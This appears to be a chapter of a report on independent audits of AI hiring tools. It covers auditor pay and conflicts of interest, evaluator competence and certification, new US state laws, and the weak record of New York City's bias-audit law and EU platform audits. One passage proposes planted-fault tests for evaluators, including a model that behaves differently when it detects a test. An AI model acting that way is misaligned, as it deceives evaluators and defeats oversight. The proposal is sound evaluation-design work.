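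Brookings accuses HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's audit in a press release. According to Brookings, the audit report acknowledged that it did not represent HireVue's models in general and did not cover the types most likely to be biased. ORCAA had not analysed any of the company's data or tested a model. The non-disclosure agreement made it harder for readers to compare the press release with the audit. A contract can prevent misrepresentation by letting the auditor publish a correction whenever the client overstates a finding.

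Both companies paid their auditors, so payment alone cannot explain why one audit was so much better. Brookings thinks it matters that the university researchers had other sources of income, while ORCAA depended directly on such contracts. This is plausible, but two cases are weak evidence, especially since the access and publication terms also differed.

### Rules on financial ties

The easiest remedy is disclosure. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be required to disclose their financial relationships, and some evaluators already check for conflicts of interest before starting work, as in the Z-Inspection process for assessing ethical risk. Disclosure lets readers be more sceptical of an evaluation the vendor paid for, but it doesn't show them how much the payment affected it.

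Evaluators' own assurances have the same weakness. BABL AI declares in its *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) that its fee for auditing pymetrics is unrelated to its decision. But pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* describes the audit as annual and names BABL AI as the auditor. There is no sign that BABL AI distorted its findings, but its declaration cannot rule out that the hope of being hired again influenced them.

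Other rules forbid the tie altogether. Kalkar and colleagues would bar people from evaluating a company in which they or close relatives own shares. They would also ban evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as a US law of 2002 restricts what financial auditors can sell to their clients. The drawback of such a ban is that the person who finds a flaw often has the best idea of how to fix it. Much of ORCAA's work for HireVue was suggesting improvements, which HireVue would have had to get from someone else under this rule.

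Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. These would make evaluators less tempted to please a future employer or go easy on a former one. They would also shrink an already small pool of evaluators, since many of the people who understand these systems work for the companies that build them.

Koivula and Tlaie recommend replacing an evaluator after a set period. The new evaluator has less reason to protect a long relationship, but has to learn the system from the beginning. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest that assigning auditors for more than a year at a time may be better in complex fields.

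Under Gujarat's ordinary system, auditors were rotated, had to be certified and could lose their certification, yet they still reported false readings on a large scale. Such rules probably achieve little if the client can choose a lenient firm and nobody checks the work. An Illinois law of July 2026 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits from 2028 by people who are "financially independent" of them, though only for catastrophic risks.

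### Taking the choice away from the developer

A pooled fund lets developers pay for evaluation without paying their own evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spends between $19 billion and $100 billion would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund and use it to select and pay the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, provide the initial funding, so the companies would have some influence at the start.

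The formula would not work for hiring software. At 0.05% of capital spending, a vendor would have to spend about $209 million before its fee covered the $104,465 cost of the pymetrics audit. A fixed fee for each audit would be more practical, perhaps with a lower fee for small firms.

Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory fund, because a voluntary one depends on goodwill. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, illustrates the problem. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, and separate trustees protect the board's members from dismissal. But the board will run out of money unless Meta keeps adding more. By contrast, US law requires drug companies to pay fees that support the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products.

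Under the scheme that Kalkar and colleagues describe, one body would decide which evaluators are qualified and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them:

1. Qualified evaluators submit a plan and a price for each job.
2. A committee rejects inadequate plans, then compares the costs of the others. If several evaluators are suitable, it rotates the work or holds a competition.
3. The developer may object that the chosen evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks a necessary skill, but may not pick a replacement.
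4. The administrator pays when the evaluator completes agreed stages of the work, never according to the conclusion. Evaluators earn nothing extra for finding more failures, which would create the opposite bias.
5. A reserve pays for repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can block them.

This keeps the main elements of the Gujarat reform, except that evaluators compete for work instead of receiving it at random. Competition makes it easier to match an evaluator's skills to the system, but it gives the committee more discretion. Companies that cannot choose their evaluators may try to influence the committee. Most of the necessary institutions do not exist yet, and the fund would need legislation.

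A regulator can also choose the evaluator without setting up a fund. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to undergo an outside review at the firm's expense. Either the regulator or the firm may appoint the reviewer. When the regulator does, the firm still pays but cannot pick a lenient reviewer.

Public funding would end evaluators' financial dependence on developers, but taxpayers would bear the cost, and a government can cut the budget of an evaluator it dislikes. Governments also deploy learning systems themselves, for example to detect benefit fraud, so a publicly funded evaluator may face the same conflict of interest when it assesses government systems. The US government and the motor industry both fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution and keeps its sponsors away from the committees that review its research. Charitable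 grants avoid some of these problems, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

### The case for paid evaluators

Companies choose and pay their auditors in nearly every field. Duflo and colleagues knew of no market for outside audits in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly. Investors still rely on company accounts, and Koivula and Tlaie cite the German inspection bodies known as TÜV as a successful model. These bodies grew out of an association that business owners founded to inspect their own boilers.

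Part of the explanation is that auditors have a reputation to protect. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate firms could charge more. Brookings gives the example of Ernst & Young, whose reputation suffered after it missed an alleged $2 billion fraud at the payments company Wirecard. Financial auditors also have detailed professional standards, and investors can sue them for negligence.

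In 2021, Brookings found that audits of algorithms largely lacked these supports. Reputation is the hardest to supply. When a company collapses, it is clear that its auditor missed something, but rejected applicants rarely learn that a model treated them unfairly, so a lenient bias auditor could keep a good reputation for years.

Relying on unpaid evaluators also carries risks. Wilson and colleagues considered working for free but decided against it, partly because the audit needed graduate students' labour. They also feared setting a precedent that only unpaid audits count as objective, which would exclude academics and journalists who cannot afford to work without pay. An unpaid evaluator may still depend on the developer for access to the code and data, and a developer that chooses whom to admit can favour lenient evaluators.

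A fee for a bias audit is least worrying when the evaluator does not need the client's business, receives payment before reporting, and publishes enough for others to repeat the calculation. A university team can often meet these conditions. A small firm that depends on annual audits would find the first very hard to meet, however honest its staff, and has the most to gain from a fund that assigns audits to evaluators.

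## What an evaluator must know, and how that can be shown

An evaluator who is independent of the vendor has no reason to hide a bias, but may not know where to look for it or may measure it badly.

### Five kinds of knowledge

An evaluation of bias or ethical risk needs people who understand statistics and machine learning, the field where the system is used, the law, ethics, and the lives of the people affected. In the hiring example, a lack of knowledge in each area leads to a different kind of mistake.

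An evaluator who is weak in statistics might compare the pass rates of 20 groups with everyone else's and report any difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if the model treated every group alike. An evaluator might also measure the wrong thing. For example, a model could do well on a public test of gender stereotypes and still mark people down for career breaks. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells third-party evaluators to check construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure.

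Someone who knows statistics but not recruitment might check only the model's pass rates, and not who is then interviewed. Suppose the supermarket's recruiters have time to interview only the 100 highest-scoring applicants, and 80 of these are men. The interview rates are then 8% for men and 2% for women, and the impact ratio falls from 0.70 to 0.25. Knowing the field also helps an evaluator judge errors. The Network's guide points out that one employer may care most about not missing strong candidates, and another about filtering out weak ones. The model in the example passes 60% of the qualified applicants (372 of 620), and 73% of those it passes are qualified (372 of 510). The first figure matters more to a supermarket that cannot fill its vacancies.

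An evaluator who measures bias correctly can still give bad advice by getting the law wrong. A statistician might suggest a lower cut-off score for women, which would immediately close the gap with men. But in the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for men and women on employment tests, and a hiring model's score may well count as such a test. In the EU, an evaluator who collected applicants' ethnicity without a legal basis might have to delete the data.

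An evaluator needs ethical reasoning even when the numbers look good. The vendor could also close the gap by rejecting 90 of the 300 men the model now passes. Both groups would have a selection rate of 21%, for an impact ratio of 1.00, but no woman would be better off. An evaluator who looked only at the ratio would have no reason to object.

An evaluator who knows the people affected can notice applicants missing from the data. Suppose that 60 blind people start the supermarket's online form, and 45 of them run out of time because the form works badly with the software that reads it aloud. Of the 15 who finish, the model passes five. The pass rate in the log is 33%, higher than the men's, but only 8% of the blind people who started the form passed. A blind tester would probably notice the problem within minutes. Kalkar and colleagues cite a framework by Waters (2025) that calls for disabled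 people and accessibility experts on testing teams, and for tests in the homes and workplaces where people use a system.

Few people have all this knowledge, so a good evaluation usually needs a team. Its members also have to know enough about one another's subjects to know when to ask for help. For example, a statistician who proposes separate cut-off scores will consult a lawyer only if they suspect the proposal raises a legal question.

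### Whether expertise and background change the findings

Most of the evidence that expertise matters is indirect. In a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026), which Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. Their ratings don't show whether technical experts find more bias.

The joint tests provide somewhat better evidence. The AI markers generally disagreed with human reviewers most often about answers in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and someone who could not read those languages would have had to accept the AI's marks. The results therefore depended partly on who could check them, although the human reviewers may not always have been right.

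The Network's guide advises evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, but the overall result can hide poor performance on a small group. If an automated marker agrees with reviewers on 95% of English answers and 70% of Kiswahili ones, its overall agreement on a sample of 90 English and 10 Kiswahili answers is 92.5%, which looks reassuring. An evaluator who expected trouble with Kiswahili would check more of those answers and report the languages separately.

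Expertise does not protect people from their own assumptions. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Dror (2020) on how bias can affect what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present results, even without conscious intent. They add that forensic science had to develop safeguards for this reason. The danger is greater when evaluators share a background, because they may all overlook the same thing. A team of engineers who have never taken a career break could check one another's calculations carefully and still not think to test how the system treats people who have.

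None of this evidence measures how much a particular kind of knowledge adds to a bias audit. To find out, researchers could give the same faulty hiring model to statisticians, recruiters and rejected applicants, and record which faults each group found. They would also need to test mixed teams, since people with different knowledge may find more faults together than the same number of specialists in one subject.

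### Certificates, accreditation and track records

A supermarket that wants to hire an evaluator cannot easily judge any of this for itself. It has to rely on some outward sign of competence, and each has a weakness:

| Sign of competence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A personal certificate | The holder once passed an exam | How well the holder works on a real system |
| Accreditation of a firm | The firm met an outside body's requirements | Whether the people on this job know the field |
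| A track record | The quality of earlier published work | Confidential work, and the ability of newcomers |
| A test on systems with planted faults | How often the evaluator finds faults that are known to exist | Faults that the test's designers did not think of |

Kalkar and colleagues propose a certificate for evaluators that holders would have to renew periodically, with versions for particular sectors or regions. They model it on a certificate in AI governance from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. They work for evaluation organisations, which would probably benefit from the public investment in training that they recommend. ForHumanity and Babl AI already certify auditors, but Kalkar and colleagues say that neither the criteria nor the institutions needed to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist yet. Without a generally recognised certificate, researchers have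 no obvious group of holders to compare with other auditors, so we don't yet know whether a certificate predicts better audits.

For firms, the most relevant international standard is ISO/IEC 42006:2025. It sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, which are the procedures an organisation uses to run its AI. A firm that meets the standard should be able to check whether a vendor has a procedure for bias testing and follows it. Calculating whether women pass as often as men is a different job and may need different people, which a supermarket might not realise when it sees that a firm is accredited.

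Kalkar and colleagues would avoid this confusion by approving evaluators for defined categories of work. An organisation approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be allowed to assess a company's defences against hackers. By the same reasoning, experience with frontier models should not qualify anyone to audit hiring software.

An evaluator's track record is harder to misread, because a client can look at the work itself. But confidentiality agreements keep many audits private, and a new organisation has no past audits to publish. A long list of past clients is weaker evidence than one published audit, since a firm may keep its clients by being lenient.

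### Tests with planted faults

Forensic laboratories test their staff on cases where the testers already know the answer, and Kalkar and colleagues recommend the same for AI evaluators. The testers could build hiring models with known faults. One might penalise career breaks, another drop unreadable CVs from the log, and a third behave differently when it detects a test. They would also include fair models, because otherwise an evaluator could get full marks by calling every model biased.

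Such a test needs enough cases to distinguish good evaluators from weak ones. Suppose the pass mark is eight faults out of ten. An evaluator who finds 90% of faults has a 93% chance of passing, but one who finds 60% still has a 17% chance. With 30 faults and a pass mark of 24, the chances are 97% and 2%. These figures assume that finding one fault does not make it easier to find another. Building 30 faulty systems would be expensive, but many evaluators could take the same test as long as nobody leaked the answers.

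People may also work more carefully in an exam than on an ordinary job. Kalkar and colleagues therefore suggest adding test cases to routine work where feasible, without telling evaluators which cases are tests. Kalkar and colleagues also propose that an accredited body run the scheme under ISO/IEC 17043:2023, a standard for organisations that offer proficiency tests.

Passing a test would show that an evaluator can apply a method, but not that the method is reliable. An evaluator could infer sex from first names exactly as instructed and still get an impact ratio of 0.81 when the true ratio is 0.70. Kalkar and colleagues want separate studies of what each method can reliably establish, and they want evaluators to say when no method is reliable enough to answer a question.

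### Who may act as an evaluator under US state laws

Three US states passed laws in 2026 that affect who may evaluate AI systems. California has two, whose texts appear in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The others are the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, and the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which began as HB 5222. Their demands vary a great deal:

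| Law | Whom it covers | How it treats competence | Who has to hire an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit", from 2029 | The team must together have the necessary knowledge and skills | Nobody |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that want official recognition, with criteria due by 2028 | The state must consider whether staff have "sufficient technical expertise" | Nobody |
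| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors of large frontier developers, from 2028 | Auditors need "demonstrated competence" | Large frontier developers, every year |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Up to five organisations in a pilot scheme | The state's consumer protection department approves them | Nobody |

AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors, who must list any certificates they hold, describe their services in up to 500 words, and submit a standard operating procedure that explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. They may redact trade secrets from the procedure. The law does not require an exam or any particular certificate, and the register must state that registration is not an endorsement by the state. A company choosing an auditor could use the register to compare stated methods, but would still have to judge whether they were sound. The state agency in charge may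 adopt further professional standards, including on competence.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants doing assurance work as meeting its standards on independence and competence if they follow the rules of their own profession. Those rules require professional competence, but an accountant's licence is no evidence of skill in machine learning. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that AI assurance needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance and controls, because neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in how these rules develop.

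SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are evaluators that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. Companies, universities and non-profits can apply, and must set out their qualifications and proposed methods. The minimum criteria mention technical expertise, but not knowledge of the field of use, the law or the people affected. The agency could add these, though SB 813 may lead it to favour technical skill. The working groups that advise the agency must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, while the agency may consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate".

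An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission develop standards for assessing AI systems. The final law instead requires the agency to identify and consider existing standards. Using existing standards is quicker, but it leaves the agency with little to apply where no good standard exists, as with many ethical risks.

The Illinois law covers developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it would not apply to a typical vendor of hiring software. Its audits concern catastrophic risk. The competence it requires of auditors includes experience employing or contracting technical experts in the safety of frontier models. This requirement is sensible for a firm that audits such models, but a new university group might have the expertise without any experience of hiring experts.

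Connecticut law requires an institute at the University of Connecticut to evaluate the state's pilot scheme and report by 31 January 2029. The institute may consider how effective the verification standards were, how many companies took part, and whether the pilot met its targets for reducing harm. The law does not suggest having approved and unapproved evaluators assess the same systems, which would be the most direct way to learn whether the state had approved the better evaluators.

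The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also sets requirements for the work itself. According to the Network's guide, it requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the conclusion must follow from the test and hold outside it, and repeating the test must give the same result. Certification is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting these requirements. But whoever checks the evaluation must know enough to tell whether it meets them, so the question becomes whether the checker is competent.

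### What the White House accord leaves undefined

On 29 September 2026, six leading AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House that calls on them to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. They have now agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

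The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls. An auditor hired on time could start work a month before there were any standards to check against. This matters less if the auditor helps to identify what the standards should cover, but that auditor would later be judging partly its own work.

Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors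 from competitors who undercut them by doing the work badly.

Both commentators sell audits, and strict qualifications would benefit firms that already have them. Their criticism is still reasonable, because a client who cannot tell good audits from bad ones has little reason to pay more for a good one. The accord concerns the safety of frontier models, so even an excellent audit under it might reveal nothing about whether an employer's hiring software treats women fairly.

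### How high to set the bar

According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors. It warned that a register without such standards would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, called the bill a good first step.

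The risk the Chamber describes is real, although the Chamber speaks for companies that auditors may examine and so has its own reasons to prefer delay. Registered auditors in California will have to show their registration number in advertisements, and customers may mistake this for a licence despite the small print on the state's website. But without a register, anyone can sell a bias audit, and clients have no central place to look up an auditor or report misconduct.

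Strict entry rules could shut out academics, reporters and community groups. Even California's light rules might affect some of them, because AB 1405 applies to anyone who conducts a covered audit, whether or not they charge for it. The law defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law. A newspaper that sent invented applications to the supermarket would probably not be covered, because it would be testing results from outside the company. A women's organisation that reviewed the supermarket's bias testing at the company's request might have to register and pay a fee.

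The rules can set high standards for the work without favouring large firms. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a small evaluator could demonstrate good quality management with detailed written methods and declarations of conflicts of interest, instead of employing a compliance team. Several organisations could also qualify together, with one of them answerable for the result. For the hiring model, a university could calculate the selection rates while a women's organisation designed the tests for career breaks. Kalkar and colleagues would also use part of their proposed compulsory fund for training, proficiency tests and other support for new entrants.

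An open test with planted faults would suit this approach well because anyone could take it, even without a degree or a famous client. Its fairness would depend on who chose the faults. If engineers planted only errors in code and statistics, a group of blind job seekers would probably fail, and the examiners would never learn that the group could have spotted a form that timed out before blind applicants could finish it.

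## How evaluators are held to account, and what compulsory audits have shown

Even a competent, independent evaluator can do careless work. Evaluations are easier to trust if others can detect bad work and the evaluator then loses something for it, such as money, clients or the right to practise.

### Ways of checking an evaluator

There are at least six ways to do this, and each has a blind spot:

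| Check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Doubtful choices that the report admits to | Work that did not follow the published method |
| Kept working papers | Dropped records, discarded drafts, pressure from the client | Questions that the evaluator never asked |
| Repetition by a second team | Wrong sums and invented results | Flaws in data or methods that both teams share |
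| Complaints | Problems that no expert thought to look for | Harm that its victims cannot see |
| Removal from a register | Repeated misconduct by one evaluator | Anything that nobody has detected yet |
| Legal liability | Negligence that caused a provable loss | Small losses spread over many people |

In the hiring example, the auditor raised the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.84 by leaving out incomplete applications. If the report mentions the exclusion, readers can object to it. If it doesn't, the exclusion should still be visible in the working papers, the files behind the report such as the original data, the code and the correspondence with the client. They would show 2,000 applicants in the data and only 1,650 in the calculation. A second team would notice only if it got all 2,000 records, because the 1,650 would again give a ratio of 0.84. In the Gujarat experiment, the engineers who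 re-checked pollution readings avoided this problem by going back to the plants and measuring again.

Removal from a register and legal liability can punish bad work only after somebody detects it. Suppose a lenient report brings an auditor $50,000 of further business, and there is a 5% chance that anyone finds out. To deter an auditor who thinks only of money, the penalty must exceed $50,000 ÷ 0.05, or $1 million, which a small firm may be unable to pay. If re-checks raise the chance of discovery to 50%, a penalty of just over $100,000 is enough.

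It is also unclear whether the vendor, the employer or the evaluator would be liable if a hiring tool passed an evaluation and then turned out to discriminate. fathomai's article *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from a group that promotes independent verification organisations, describes liability as almost entirely unresolved. According to the article, this uncertainty discourages new evaluators, stops employers from relying on an evaluation as a legal defence, and gives insurers little basis for covering the work. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, says in the article that he would like to see insurance designed for the profession.

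A court deciding whether an auditor was negligent would want to know what a careful auditor does. Brown says no firm standard yet defines sufficient testing, so the auditor who dropped the incomplete applications could reply that other firms do the same. A clear statement of what the auditor examined would help. Kalkar and colleagues want every finding to apply only to a stated version, use and set of conditions, with the exclusions listed. The evaluator would then be accountable for the version it tested, but not for an update the vendor released a month later.

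### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. It passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), explains what the law requires.

Employers and employment agencies may use an "automated employment decision tool" for jobs based in the city only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The vendor has no duty to have the tool audited.

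The law covers screening at any stage after a person has applied, but only if the tool replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the city's test, which is met if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If a supermarket gives a model's score 30% of the weight, an interview 40% and references 30%, the law does not apply. A rival using the same model would be covered if it gave the score 40% and the interview 30%.

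The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure can hide a large disparity. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00, even if the employer interviews only the highest scorers and most of those are men.

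The data should come from real use of the tool, and several employers may pool their records. If there are too few records, the auditor may use "test data", for which the city has set no requirements. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but may not guess applicants' race or sex. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret that evidence.

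Auditors are not independent under the law if they work for the employer or the vendor, have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. The employer still picks the auditor and does not need the city's approval.

The employer must publish a summary of the results, including the source of the data, the rates and ratios for each group, and the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it doesn't stop an employer with a bad result from using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

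### Employers with no published audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for published audits in autumn 2023. They searched as a job applicant might, for up to half an hour per employer. Only 18 of the employers had published an audit report, and 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had a report.

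The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no report may not use a tool at all, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may have an audit that it prefers not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell which of these employers should have complied. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may differ for supermarkets and warehouses.

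The published reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.80. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.80, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Selective publication could easily produce such figures. Suppose that 100 employers commission audits and half get a ratio below 0.80. If 20 employers with good results publish them and only one with a bad result does, 20 of the 21 published reports, or 95%, will show a ratio of 0.80 or higher.

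Employers had good reason to be selective. A published ratio of 0.70 could help rejected applicants sue. The fine for not publishing was at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, and the city could impose it only if it detected the violation. The problem came from the law's loose scope and weak enforcement, so better auditors could not have solved it.

### Problems with the audits themselves

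The companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), is based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023. Getting access to data was one of the auditors' biggest difficulties. The employer needs the audit, but the vendor often has the data and has no duty to hand them over. Some auditors found that non-disclosure agreements between the employer and the vendor also hindered access. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get the necessary records.

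Independence was also a problem. The interviewees offered four services: preparing companies for an audit, carrying it out, advising on how to fix what it found, and certifying that somebody else's audit was sound. They disagreed about which of these an independent auditor could combine. Some employers had asked another of their departments to do the audit and called it independent, although the city's guide rules out anyone who works for the employer.

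Some audits relied on guesses about applicants' race or sex despite the ban. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, as in the national population. If an auditor assigns sex at random on that assumption, then on average half the labels will be wrong and the audit will find no disparity, however biased the tool is.

Interviews cannot show how common such practices were, and auditors have a commercial interest in stricter audit laws. The published reports provide firmer evidence. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports.

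Test data appeared in 16% of the reports. In some cases, the auditor invented the applicants' scores with a random number function. Such an audit cannot detect bias, because the tool did not produce the scores.

Missing data were a more widespread problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, more applicants had missing data than complete data. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose that a group has *n* known applicants, *s* of whom passed, and that the group of another *x* applicants is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its selection rate would be between

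*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

For example, if a tool passes 30% of men and 270 of 1,000 women, the auditor reports an impact ratio of 0.90. If another 300 applicants did not state their sex and all were women who failed, the women's pass rate would be 270 ÷ 1,300, or 20.8%, and the ratio would be 0.69. If all 300 were women who passed, the ratio would be 1.46. In audits that disclosed the number of missing people, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80 under the first assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is extreme. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest.

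Even taking the reported figures as accurate, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. All of these low ratios compared groups by race or by race and sex together, and none by sex alone. The contrast with the nine low ratios out of 386 is smaller than it looks, because an audit with dozens of ratios counts towards the 53% even if only one is low. The later sample was also much larger.

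Other faults suggest a lack of competence or care. Some reports gave a selection rate that did not match the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1. This should be impossible when the denominator is the highest group's rate, but auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though the vast majority of applicants had missing data. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

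They also found identical results in reports from different employers. All of these reports came from DCI Consulting Group, and nearly all concerned tools made by HireVue. Pooled data may explain this, and the law allows pooling. But an applicant cannot tell from such a report how that particular employer treats people.

Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for civil rights and so is not neutral. But they have published their data and code, so anyone can check the figures.

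### The city as enforcer

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's first two years of enforcement and called the enforcement "ineffective". The department relied mostly on complaints. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline referred one caller to the employer the complaint was about.

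The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning the quality of the audits and others the auditors' independence, the data or the way employers had posted the results. In its own review, the department had neither used its formal workbook nor consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both. We don't know how many of the 17 were real violations, because the department declined to investigate them all fully.

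The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It refused to look into why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It said its resources were limited and it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it is unlikely to see much evidence, because it relies on complaints and misses three quarters of the calls. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied, but their account of the main findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

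Local Law 144 also gives the city little power over auditors. Its fines apply to employers, and since there is no list of approved auditors, the city cannot strike a bad one off. *Auditing Work* recommends an oversight body like the one for American financial auditors, and an ombudsman to handle complaints and disputes.

The department changed direction in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's early priorities. His AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

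A larger staff could fix the complaints process and re-check more audits. It would have more trouble with employers who say the law doesn't cover their tools, because an inspector would have to find out how much weight each employer's recruiters actually give to a score. If the EEOC withdraws its guidelines, employers may be less afraid to publish low ratios, though rejected applicants could still use those ratios in court.

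### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The compulsory audits under the EU's Digital Services Act avoid some of New York's mistakes. Article 37 requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The company that runs the platform is responsible, so there is no separate vendor to persuade. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer questions.

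Article 37 is also stricter about independence. An auditor may not charge a fee that depends on the result, audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or sell the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the year before or after it. Auditors need technical skill and proven expertise in risk management. Article 37 audits have attracted management consultancies that, as *Auditing Work* notes, were not carrying out audits under New York's law.

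The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, the opinion must be based on reasonable assurance, meaning a high but not absolute level of confidence. If the opinion is less than positive, the platform has a month to say what it will do about the auditor's recommendations or justify ignoring them, an obligation that New York employers don't have.

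But the audits cover compliance with the Act, and most of its duties are much vaguer than an impact ratio. A platform must assess the risk of discrimination and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" steps to reduce it. One auditor might accept a written policy as evidence that LinkedIn had done this for its job advertisements, while another might want to measure how often women and men see the advertisements. Both could give a positive opinion, and readers might wrongly assume that the two opinions mean the same thing.

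Auditors may also decline to give an opinion on something they could not audit, provided they explain why. A report with no negative findings may therefore contain no conclusion about discrimination, so readers have to check for disclaimers as well as verdicts.

On paper, the EU handles access better than New York does. Independence is still a weak point because the platform chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform. Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the audit, because the platform may remove confidential information from the published report, although regulators receive the full version. Researchers could test an auditor's conclusions against platforms' internal data, but only if regulators approve their requests for it.

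### The case for an imperfect first law

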